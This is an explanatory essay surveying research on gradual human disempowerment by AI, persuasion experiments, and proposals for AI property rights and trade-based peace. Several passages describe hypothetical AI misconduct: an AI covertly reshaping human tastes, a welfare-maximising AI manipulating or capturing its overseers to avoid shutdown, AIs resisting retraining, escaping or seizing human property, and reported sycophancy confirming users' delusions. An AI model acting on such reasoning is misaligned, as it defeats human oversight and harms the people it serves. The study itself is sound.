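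Current law might not prevent this. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, it is unclear which private uses of space would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and the US takes a very permissive view of companies that extract resources there. Forethought suggests that countries could require international approval for large claims, perhaps only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, so that the rule wouldn't burden small projects now.

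An AI system might not need investors. In his interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel brought up von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials they find in each solar system. Trammell considered a case in which the law recognised such a probe as a person that owned itself. It and its copies could then claim one solar system after another without borrowing money or buying anything from a human.

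Whether the probes took anything from anyone would depend on the rules people had made beforehand. If a treaty had already given every country a share of those resources, the probes would be taking other people's property.

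## Institutions and values drift away from people

People influence the world mostly through institutions. Companies respond to customers, governments to voters, and newspapers to readers. AI could weaken that influence even if nobody loses property. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment to describe how this might happen through many sensible decisions to replace people with AI, without a coup, a plot among AI systems or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

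### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly to implicit control, which comes from institutions' need for human work and thought. Because of that need, institutions have to keep people fed, educated and fairly cooperative, whether or not anyone demands it.

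A cup of coffee depends on people as both workers and consumers. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it to earn a living, without a law requiring it, and the customer can pay because she also does work that somebody wants. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did the work and much of the buying, there would be less reason to produce coffee.

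States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials who use their judgment. A benefits officer might overlook a missed deadline because the claimant was in hospital. If AI drafts the laws, interprets them and applies them, Kulveit and colleagues expect that the law could become too complicated for people to use without asking another AI.

Their argument about culture is less familiar. They describe ideas and habits as competing to spread, and until now all of them have needed human hosts. Recipes and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that used them. Harmful ideologies spread too, but one that destroyed its followers eventually had no one left to spread it. If AI systems can write, pass on and respond to ideas themselves, such an ideology would no longer need human followers to survive.

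A small example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

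People could lose influence in this way and still live well. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Artists from these peoples have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even necessities.

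The implicit part of the argument is hard to test because nobody has seen a modern society that doesn't need people. Oil states come closest, and they differ widely in how they treat their people, as Oman and Equatorial Guinea show.

### One change in three systems

Suppose a company sells an AI teacher that costs a tenth as much as a human one and gets better exam results. Schools buy it, so human teachers lose their wages and local shops lose the teachers' business. The teachers' union can still strike, but lessons continue without its members.

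The company is now rich enough to hire lobbyists and sponsor children's television, and it has a commercial reason to do both. Children who have learned from patient machines since age five grow up preferring them to most adults. When a politician proposes that every class should have a human teacher, young voters find the idea old-fashioned.

Once taxes on AI companies have replaced taxes on wages, the government needs skilled workers less, and in a bad year ministers cut the schools budget. Employers have already stopped training young people for jobs they expect AI to do. The next generation is therefore less able to compete with AI, so firms replace more of them, and the company that makes the AI teacher grows again.

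Every decision in this story makes sense to the person who makes it, and every AI teacher does what its school asks.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the three systems can do harm as well as good. States regulate companies and public opinion restrains both, but for decades the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence both government policy and attitudes to smoking. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If the government pays the unemployed teachers an income, they escape poverty, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If it decides what AI may teach, it gains power over what children believe. Giving voters more power over the government helps only if the AI teachers haven't already changed what the voters want.

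Competition can push people to hand work over to AI even when every machine obeys somebody. A head teacher who insists on human staff may lose pupils to the school down the road, and a country that insists on them may fall behind its rivals. People could choose differently only by acting together, so at this stage they have failed to coordinate, much like rival groups with obedient AI who lose most of what they value by competing. They have lost control once AI systems run so much that people couldn't take the decisions back even if they all agreed to.

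### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano had described a similar future in *What failure looks like* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues quote. He expected machine learning to make people better at getting what they can measure, and thought this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A police force, for instance, could meet a target for fewer reported crimes by making crimes harder to report. Christiano also thought training could produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence until they dominate a system, which might then break down suddenly. Gradual disempowerment could happen without such behaviour, but would be worse with it.

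The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI into decisive and accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that weaken a society until a shock causes it to collapse permanently. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the harms Kasirzadeh has in mind, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. A country might survive a banking crisis in ordinary times, but not after hackers had spent years damaging its power grid and its citizens had stopped believing the news.

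Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore ends in collapse, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario the institutions may run better than ever, but for purposes that have little to do with people.

### When AI changes what people want

An institution that responds perfectly to people's wishes can still lead to strange outcomes if those wishes change. They could change because AI speeds up the competition among ideas, or because an AI system deliberately changes them. Katja Grace argues in *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024) that an AI system with unusual values might get more of what it wants by changing people's wishes than by trying to take over the world.

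Grace says people's deepest values may be stable, but their tastes change a lot. The same person might want eleven children if born in one century and cat-shaped cushions if born in another. An AI system that is cleverer and more persistent than most people, but not powerful enough to seize the world, could therefore promote its tastes openly. In her example, a system that wants red vertical stripes near the letter X could design a flag, invent slang or make videos. If it already talked to billions of people a day, it could simply take for granted in those conversations that such stripes are desirable.

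Grace argues that having 1% of the world might bring something like 1% of the future on average, and so doubts that controlling everything is worth far more than controlling a little, as people who worry about takeover often assume. If an AI system had one chance in a thousand of seizing everything and got nothing if it failed, it would gain 0.1% of the future on average. If it could instead persuade people to give its tastes 1% of the future, it would gain ten times as much, and nobody would try to switch it off for attempting a coup.

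The argument is weakest on whether a 1% share would last. Grace notes that its holder could lose everything in later conflicts or end up with everything, and she isn't sure whether the share would grow or shrink on average. Invested wealth can keep its share by growing, but each generation has to pick up a taste afresh, and most fashions fade. An AI system might keep a taste from fading by talking to everyone for centuries. Her argument also applies only if the AI system can get what it wants by changing people's more superficial wants. Persuading people to let it turn the Moon into computers would be much harder.

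If Grace is right, fewer AI systems would hide their aims while waiting for a chance to seize power, and the ones that campaigned openly would be easier to notice. But powerful attempts to change human values could begin long before any AI system was able to take over, and she writes that, at worst, people might have lost everything of value by that point. She also describes a harmless version, in which AI satisfies some obscure urge of its own by gradually changing the symbols people write with, and people go on enjoying their conversations. She presents this as a thought she hasn't worked through.

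### Persuasion and loss of power

Teachers, friends and advertisers change what people want all the time, so influence alone can't count as a loss of power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact test for individuals, who are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

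Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could mislead her into thinking the forest is degraded scrubland. It could give her accurate facts but pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, which isn't how she really ranks them. Or she could ask it to draft her letter to the council, then send a draft that misstates her view. But she loses no power in this sense merely because she changes her behaviour, defers to good advice or forgets a skill she no longer needs, such as navigating by the stars.

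The second part of the test is the hardest to apply, because people's values always come from somewhere. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many past cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. A woman who learned to love forests from her grandmother also got that value from someone else. It seems more useful to ask how the influence worked: whether she had accurate information, could hear other views and could still change her mind.

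A society could pass that test for each person and still lose control of its direction. For example, half the world might ask the same AI system what to cook, and the system might always list a meat-free dish first, without lying or stopping anyone from scrolling down. Ten years later, those people might eat half as much meat. If the system had favored steak, they might eat more meat instead. Each person would have chosen freely, but the system's preference would have determined whether the population ate more meat or less.

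A famous chef can do the same on a smaller scale, but people can turn to rival chefs and know roughly what each one likes. An AI system's influence looks more like a loss of power when people can't discover its preference, can't find an assistant with a different one, or have changed so much that they no longer want to look. If a company chose the preference, it gains the power that its users lose, but if nobody chose it, the influence comes from the AI system alone.

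### Evidence from experiments and real conversations

The most direct evidence for gradual disempowerment would be an institution that served people worse because it had come to need them less. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP and the proportions of major corporate decisions it makes and popular media it creates. Studies so far measure effects on individuals or on simulated people.

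The strongest results concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

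Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions 4.7 points more than the control chat did. Winners of a persuasion tournament moved them 7.2 points more, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3 points more. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

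The debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to replies about as short and slow as a human's. Without those limits, it had averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI won mainly by supplying more information faster. If that information is accurate, this is how persuasion ought to work, and it would be odd to call the people who changed their minds disempowered. In the last experiment, which involved real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

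These experiments show that AI can persuade people very well, but the researchers told it what to argue for, so the results provide no evidence about what an AI system would promote on its own. The opinion scores were also measured right after one conversation with one persuader. In an election, both sides could use AI, and their efforts might partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that such contests would then depend on who has the most powerful AI, which is closer to concentration of power.

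Sharma and colleagues studied real-world use by having AI classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers did not read users' messages themselves. Two of the four work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures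 probably miss many cases, since people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the assistant.

Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment better ratings than average, so a company that trained its AI to earn good ratings might make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow bad incentives like this one more effectively than people do. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, its scores neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers. They also found that risky conversations became more common among rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025. The people leaving ratings may have changed over that period, so the researchers don't claim to know why.

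In the cases that distorted reality, Claude most often agreed too readily with what the user already believed. This can be very harmful to the user but is almost the reverse of what Grace describes. An assistant that flatters everyone pushes a conspiracy theorist and a would-be prophet in different directions, neither of which it chose. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link to the larger problem. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and their work reflects their own values less faithfully, then important work will increasingly fail to express what people care about. Sharma and colleagues can't test this because their data come from single conversations.

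An assistant can also weaken people who never talk to it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated this on a grid of five squares by five, with walls, movable boxes and three characters: a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a bystander. They measured the bystander's power by how much its actions affect where things stand three steps later. In the notation of information theory this is

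E = I(A; S₃ | S₀)

where S₀ is the starting position, A is the bystander's sequence of actions, S₃ is the position three steps later, and I is the mutual information, meaning how much knowing the actions tells you about the result. If a bystander is equally likely to choose any of four doors and each leads to a different room, E is 2 bits. If the assistant has arranged things so that every door leads to the same room, E is 0, although the bystander can still choose a door.

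Yang and colleagues added up this quantity over each run and compared it with the total when the assistant acted at random. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it did worse with the trained assistant. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of ability, and trained the assistant with two objectives. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

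| What the assistant can do | Objective: increase the user's own power | Objective: work out the user's goal and help reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The lowest and highest figures come from assistants with identical abilities. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant that focused on the user's goal froze the bystander to keep it from interfering. The other assistant estimated the user's power by assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. Some assistants did harm by inaction, leaving a bystander trapped in the corner where it started because freeing it didn't help the user.

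The researchers also tried an assistant that valued the user's and the bystander's power equally. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's power 52% of the time and made no significant difference otherwise. But the user reached fewer goals.

The percentages describe randomly generated puzzles, not real offices or cities. The bystanders followed fixed rules and couldn't complain, organise or get an assistant of their own. The experiment still supports one premise of gradual disempowerment, that AI can take influence away from people while doing exactly what its user wants.

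### Whether people would resist

Real bystanders do complain and organise, and in August 2026 Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, based a criticism on this. Jedlička argued that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it.

Much of that reaction would depend on what people believe about AI. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which a sound bank can fail because enough customers think it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, if a company lays off staff after a bad investment but the public blames AI, people may demand limits on AI.

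English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, film and television writers have struck for rules on AI, and protesters have gone on hunger strike to stop the development of advanced systems. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Countries would also react differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the US does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies more tightly, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and worldwide as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

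He goes further and proposes that the upheaval could come before the technology. If enough people expect machines to overtake them, their response could redirect or stop AI development, and the disempowerment they predicted might not happen. He calls this a "social singularity", as opposed to the technological singularity, when AI transforms the world by surpassing people.

This criticism is fair to any account in which people don't resist losing control of their institutions. But Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, protest and revolution, and their best reply is that AI would also weaken people's means of resisting. The textile workers' revolt was short-lived, and the later unrest that, on Carvalho's account, helped people win a share of wealth and power disrupted factories that still needed workers.

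Differences between countries may not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries restrict AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be those whose people have the least say. The companies profiting from AI would also have the money to argue against restrictions and, if Hackenburg and colleagues are right, AI systems that are very good at arguing for them.

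Both sides could be right about different periods. A movement that formed soon would have real bargaining power, as the striking writers did, but one that formed after AI had taken over most work would have much less. The outcome therefore depends on whether people become alarmed early enough, and a slow decline with rising incomes gives them little reason to. Jedlička's argument is better evidence that the decline would be turbulent than that it would end well. He allows that events could largely follow the gradual stories for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, and that if a government suppresses the unrest, the existing order might become stronger, perhaps permanently.

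### A benevolent system without competitors

All of this assumes that competition drives the replacement of people. If so, a world government or worldwide agreement could in principle stop it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a single AI system with no competitors could bring about much the same result, even if its makers had correctly given it the goal of human welfare.

A system whose goal is people's welfare would have no reason to kill them. But if it is certain that this goal is right and that it is pursuing it well, it would see its overseers' power to switch it off or change its goal as a risk to everyone's welfare. It could keep them from using that power without hurting anyone or taking away their formal authority, for example by making itself indispensable or by influencing them so that they never want to intervene.

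Clark argues that a system that cares about welfare could still manipulate its overseers, because there are too few of them for the harm to them to matter. Suppose 100 people oversee a system that serves 8 billion, and everyone's welfare counts equally. Even if capturing the overseers destroyed their welfare, total welfare would fall by only one part in 80 million. If it also made the system's plans secure enough to raise expected welfare by one part in a million, the gain would be 80 times the loss.

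This calculation assumes that only the overseers are worse off. If governing themselves is part of what makes people's lives go well, capturing the overseers harms all 8 billion people, and the system has a much stronger reason not to do it. Giving far more people the power to intervene would also increase the harm from capturing them. The argument fails most clearly if the system thinks it might be mistaken, because it would then want people to be able to correct it. Clark accepts this and acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common AI systems with settled goals are.

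## Whether people's present holdings would stay safe

In the story of the rich households, the courts protect people's homes and savings for a century while AI systems come to run nearly everything else. By the end, these systems could presumably overrule the courts. People would keep their property only if the systems cared about them or had some other reason to leave it alone.

### Why theft might not pay

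Barnett suggests that people's holdings might stay safe because theft costs more than trade when there is little left to steal. In the earlier growth example, people hold about 0.014% of all wealth after 50 years. AI systems that seized all of it would become only 0.014% richer. If the fighting destroyed even 0.1% of the AI systems' own wealth, they would lose about seven times as much as they gained.

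After 17 years, however, people and AI systems each hold half, and a successful theft would double the AI systems' wealth. So the argument offers little protection while AI systems are strong and people still own a lot. It could also fail later, because if AI systems became so powerful that taking everything cost them only 0.001% of their wealth, stealing 0.014% would still be profitable. The argument also covers only theft for gain, but an AI system might attack people to stop them switching it off.

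Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives a reason people's holdings could stay safe even if they were easy to steal. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's property, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. They have enough votes to change the constitution and would easily win a war. They hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that everyone else would fear being next. People who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing, so there would soon be little for the thieves to buy.

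Assadi's main historical evidence is the Bolsheviks' seizure of land and factories after 1917. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse.

Assadi proposes letting AI systems with lasting goals earn wages, own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose if confidence in property collapsed. Even an AI system that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips. AI systems wouldn't have to like people or need human workers for people's holdings to stay safe, because even if people lived entirely on rents and dividends, robbing them would frighten every other owner.

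Filan doubted that it would. Alaskans work, but people in this future would produce nothing, so a useful AI system might conclude that only useless owners were in danger. Assadi replied that AI systems that are useful today will eventually become useless too. Suppose weaker AI systems still earn wages but expect newer models to replace them, and hope to live on their savings afterwards. If the strongest systems rob people for being obsolete, the weaker ones can see that they will be next. They might strike or demand higher pay, which could cost the strongest systems more than they gained from the robbery.

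Filan pointed out that the strongest systems could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker systems could threaten to leave nothing worth stealing. He added that an economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive work. Both replies are plausible, but the first depends on how well future data centres are protected, which Filan and Assadi agreed is an open question.

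Filan also asked why a company would build an AI system that could keep its own wages. Assadi suggested that companies would train AI systems to want to hand over most of their wages, or would own a stake in what the systems earn. But a company that could make its AI want to give away its wages could presumably also make it want to leave people alone, in which case nobody would need the property scheme. Assadi answered that later AI systems may drift from the aims of the first ones, and he wants property rights to protect people if that happens.

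### From one fight to many small deals

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to reach a similar proposal. They start from current law, under which a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable the police and the government, because they would side with the owner.

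In Salib and Goldstein's model, people and AI systems can each attack the other side or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI systems down or retraining them. The table gives the model's invented payoffs, with people's first.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **People leave AI systems alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

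Whatever the AI systems do, people do better by attacking. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if the AI systems attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The AI systems face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A peace treaty between people and AI systems wouldn't prevent an attack, because a side that broke it and won would leave no court to enforce it. Giving AI systems a right not to be shut down wouldn't help much, since they would expect people to withdraw it once it became burdensome. But a court could enforce an ordinary contract, such as one in which an AI system invents a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have won by a surprise attack.

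This makes peace possible but not certain. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0, so trade is the better choice only if it trusts the other side enough. Each side would have to think the other more than 50% likely to keep the peace if peaceful trade were worth 6,000 in total, but only more than 10% likely if it were worth 14,000.

Both sides must also expect to keep trading for a long time. If each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, they could expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000, and a surprise attack would be worth more. Salib and Goldstein leave out this kind of discounting and say that including it would generally just mean peace required more trades. But planning more trades doesn't help if the players expect trading to end early. Larger trades would help, and Salib and Goldstein expect trade to make both sides much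 richer.

Trade would stop if people had nothing left to sell, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would then fail. They think it could take a long time to reach that point, even if AI did every job better than people. For example, if an hour of an AI system's time is worth $10,000 in drug research, the system gains by paying a person $50 to check a cooling pipe instead of spending ten minutes on it. But nobody will pay a person more than the cheapest machine costs, so if a simple robot can check the pipe for 50 cents, the person can earn at most 50 cents. Salib and Goldstein also limit their argument to moderately powerful AI, because a system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from it.

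The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from human societies. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading. They also cite an experiment in which giving randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had roughly equal abilities, and neither side was about to become obsolete.

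Legal rights could also discourage AI systems from breaking the law or escaping. An AI system that expects to be deleted has nothing to lose by breaking the law, but Salib and Goldstein point out that a court can punish one that has savings. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that misaligned AI agents will seek independence anyway, by escaping from their developers' computers or by asking people for legal rights. If asking sometimes worked, they would have less reason to escape.

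### Rules that protect only AI owners

AI systems might respect one another's property and still take everything people own. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares this to a man taking eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who sees him thinks he is a thief. AI systems could likewise trust one another after robbing people, because none of them would think of people as owners.

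The supplement adds that AI systems might be able to check whom they can trust, by inspecting one another's minds or jointly building a new AI system to represent them. People couldn't join such a deal because they couldn't tell an honest design from a trap. This is a serious problem for Assadi, whose argument works only if AI systems judge one another by past behaviour. He replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built system. He expects AI systems to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly.

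Assadi told Filan that people don't trade with animals mainly because animals can't understand an offer. If ants could, people might hire them to clean the insides of pipes. He also doubts that a large gap in sophistication leads to theft. A man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand how Amazon is organised, yet Amazon doesn't take his property. But a state stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller, and people in this future would have no protector stronger than the AI systems.

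Filan objected that animals do, in some sense, understand not wanting to be killed, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answered that animals kill too, so they don't keep their side of such a rule. He added that most people have never wondered how more capable beings might treat them, whereas AI systems would know that better models were coming. Filan replied that people who work on AI risk think about this a great deal, and most of them apparently still eat meat. His observation is informal, but it counts against the idea that fearing one's successors is enough to make one treat the weak well.

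Assadi finds the history of conquest more reassuring, because conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. The clearest exception he finds is Tasmania, where British settlers killed many of the island's people, removed the survivors and took the land. He blames an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared system of property. He thinks that if AI develops gradually within human institutions, humans and AIs will share a system of property before the gap becomes that large.

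But taking part of what people own may benefit AI systems even when taking everything wouldn't. Assadi describes Thomas Jefferson's plan to pressure Native Americans into giving up most of their land in return for ploughs and training in modern farming. He considers the plan economically rational, though he doesn't claim it was just. AI systems that followed Jefferson's example would leave people alive and with some property, but with far less land.

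The supplement also describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. We can predict that humans will end up in charge without knowing how it will happen. This is a good reason not to expect idle people to keep owning nearly everything. It is less convincing if people own only 0.014%, because AI systems would gain little by taking so small a share.

Assadi concedes that none of his replies helps if one AI system can overpower everyone else, including all other AI systems. This is a large part of why he puts the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at around 5–10% even if AI systems have property rights. He guesses that the risk might be twice as high without those rights.

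### Losing property within the law

People could also lose their property even if the courts enforced every contract. *On owning galaxies*, an essay criticising the hope that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies, argues that an advanced AI could get people to sign everything away in legally binding contracts. Courts can cancel a contract if one party lied, but a sufficiently persuasive AI might not need to lie. The experiments in which AI beat elite debaters make this easier to imagine, although changing someone's opinion of a policy is much easier than persuading them to give up their house.

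One protection would be property that people can't sell, such as a trust that pays them an income for life. This would limit their freedom to make good deals as well as bad ones. They could also ask their own AI system for advice, but then they would depend on its loyalty.

The essay adds that even an AI system that cared about humanity's interests might have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. A commenter replied that AI might instead go on behaving like a good remote worker who serves users and obeys the law. The officials and companies directing it would want to keep the system that had made them rich, so money could stay valuable. People's holdings would then be safe because of how companies had trained the AI, whether or not theft was profitable.

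Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that ordinary competition alone could ruin people. People get resources by earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. AI that could replace them at work would probably outdo them at the rest too. In her view, unemployment is only the most visible part of a general loss of power, and often the same problem as extinction. She allows that AI that cared about people could leave them unemployed but safe, and that a very capable system could exterminate people who still had jobs. Otherwise, she expects AI systems with their own aims to prevail, either in one step or "in a trillion small familiar ways".

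People could be worse than AI at everything and still survive. A retired woman may have no job, no political influence and no talent for investing, and still live well on her pension. She needs other people to honour her claim to the pension, which is the subject of Assadi's argument, and she needs it to buy enough to live on.

### When necessities cost too much

Suppose a household has an income of 100 and spends 10 of it on food, land and energy. Over 50 years, its income grows 4.5-fold, as human wealth does in the earlier growth example. In the same period, AI systems buy land for data centres and solar panels, and their demand raises the prices of food, land and energy 50-fold. The household now needs 500 to buy what it used to buy for 10, but its income is only 450.

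This household could have coped with a price rise of up to 45-fold. A poorer household that spent 30% of its income on the same necessities could have coped with a rise of only up to 15-fold. Average incomes could therefore look healthy while many people went hungry.

A 50-fold rise is modest compared with the growth example, in which total wealth grows about 33,000-fold in 50 years. If the supply of land stayed fixed and buyers kept spending the same fraction of their wealth on it, its price would also rise 33,000-fold. But AI systems may have little use for farmland, and better technology could produce more food from less land and energy.

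The household has lost its means of living and received nothing adequate in return. This is an intrusion on its livelihood, even though nobody stole from it or deceived it.

Owning land is one way to avoid this. If the household owned the fields and solar panels that supplied its needs, it wouldn't have to buy necessities, and higher land prices would make it richer. It would lose this protection if it sold the land and spent the money. Most city dwellers own no farmland, but a public fund could hold some for them.

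Redistribution could also help. The household is short by 50, and the landowner is earning far more from the land than before, so a tax on that income could fund a payment to cover the gap. The payment would have to rise with the price of necessities, or consist of food and energy instead of money. People would also need to keep enough political power to collect the tax, and Grace would doubt that they would.

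A law could reserve some farmland, water and electricity for people, so that AI systems couldn't bid for them. AI systems might lose very little by this. A reserve that fed everyone could be a tiny part of a fast-growing economy, although it might be a large part of Earth.

Expansion into space would ease competition for Earth's resources if AI systems could get energy and materials more cheaply there. But prices on Earth could rise long before that happened. Forethought suggests delaying large-scale mining and settlement of space, or banning the ownership of certain kinds or quantities of resources there, so that an early allocation doesn't permanently shape the future. Such limits could keep AI systems competing for Earth's resources for longer, which would make reserves on Earth more important.

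### How long the peace could last

People's holdings would be safest if many different AI systems developed under the same property laws as people, none could overpower the rest, and people had a direct claim to the land and energy they live on. It would also help if AI systems could not easily read one another's minds, because each would then have to worry about what robbing people would reveal about it to the others.

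These protections would last for different lengths of time. Trading their labour would protect people only while AI systems wanted it. The fear of being next could last as long as AI kept improving and weaker systems remained useful. Barnett's argument would grow stronger as people's share shrank, unless the cost of theft fell even faster. The most dangerous period may therefore be when AI systems no longer need human workers but people still own much of the world.

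Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which one theft makes the next more likely. He imagined each AI system having a 0.5% chance of seizing some property. With 200 such systems acting independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AI systems might police one another, as he thinks the US government should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

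Even with good policing, small risks add up. If the peace had a 0.1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Policing would also become harder as civilisation spread. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, people in nearby galaxies might not find out for millions of years. That would matter little to someone whose house and savings were on Earth, but a great deal to someone who had traded them for a distant galaxy.

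## Whether losing the future is a catastrophe if no one alive is harmed

Suppose the peace does last. In the story of the rich households, nobody ever loses a home or a pension, and people a thousand years from now still live well. AI systems, meanwhile, decide what happens to nearly everything else. Many people who worry about AI would still count this as an existential catastrophe, for the following reason:

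1. Most of the value that could ever exist lies in the future.
2. AI systems with aims of their own would realise little of it.
3. People could never get their influence back.
4. So the future would permanently lose most of the value it could have had.

The complaint is about waste, because resources that could have supported an enormous number of good lives go to something worthless instead.

### How much the future counts

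The claim that most value lies in the future depends on very large numbers. Barnett, who rejects the argument, puts the number of potential future people above 10²³. About 8 billion people are alive today, so if everyone counted equally, the living would make up less than one ten-trillionth of the total. Reducing the chance of losing the future by one in a trillion would then be worth more than 100 billion lives, over ten times the number of people alive today.

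Barnett calls it "a ghastly moral stance" to treat billions of living people as a rounding error. A moral theory can avoid this and still value the future by giving half of the total weight to the living and the other half to be shared among everyone who might come later. No tiny change in risk could then outweigh the living, but losing nearly all of the future would still be an enormous loss. His objection is therefore stronger against sacrificing people now for tiny reductions in risk than against calling the loss of the future a catastrophe.

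On person-affecting views, the claim is false, because an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody in particular, and it can't be bad for a happy person who never comes to exist. The story of the rich households then contains no catastrophe unless somebody who does exist suffers, such as a later generation that the AI systems neglect, or the AI systems themselves if they can suffer.

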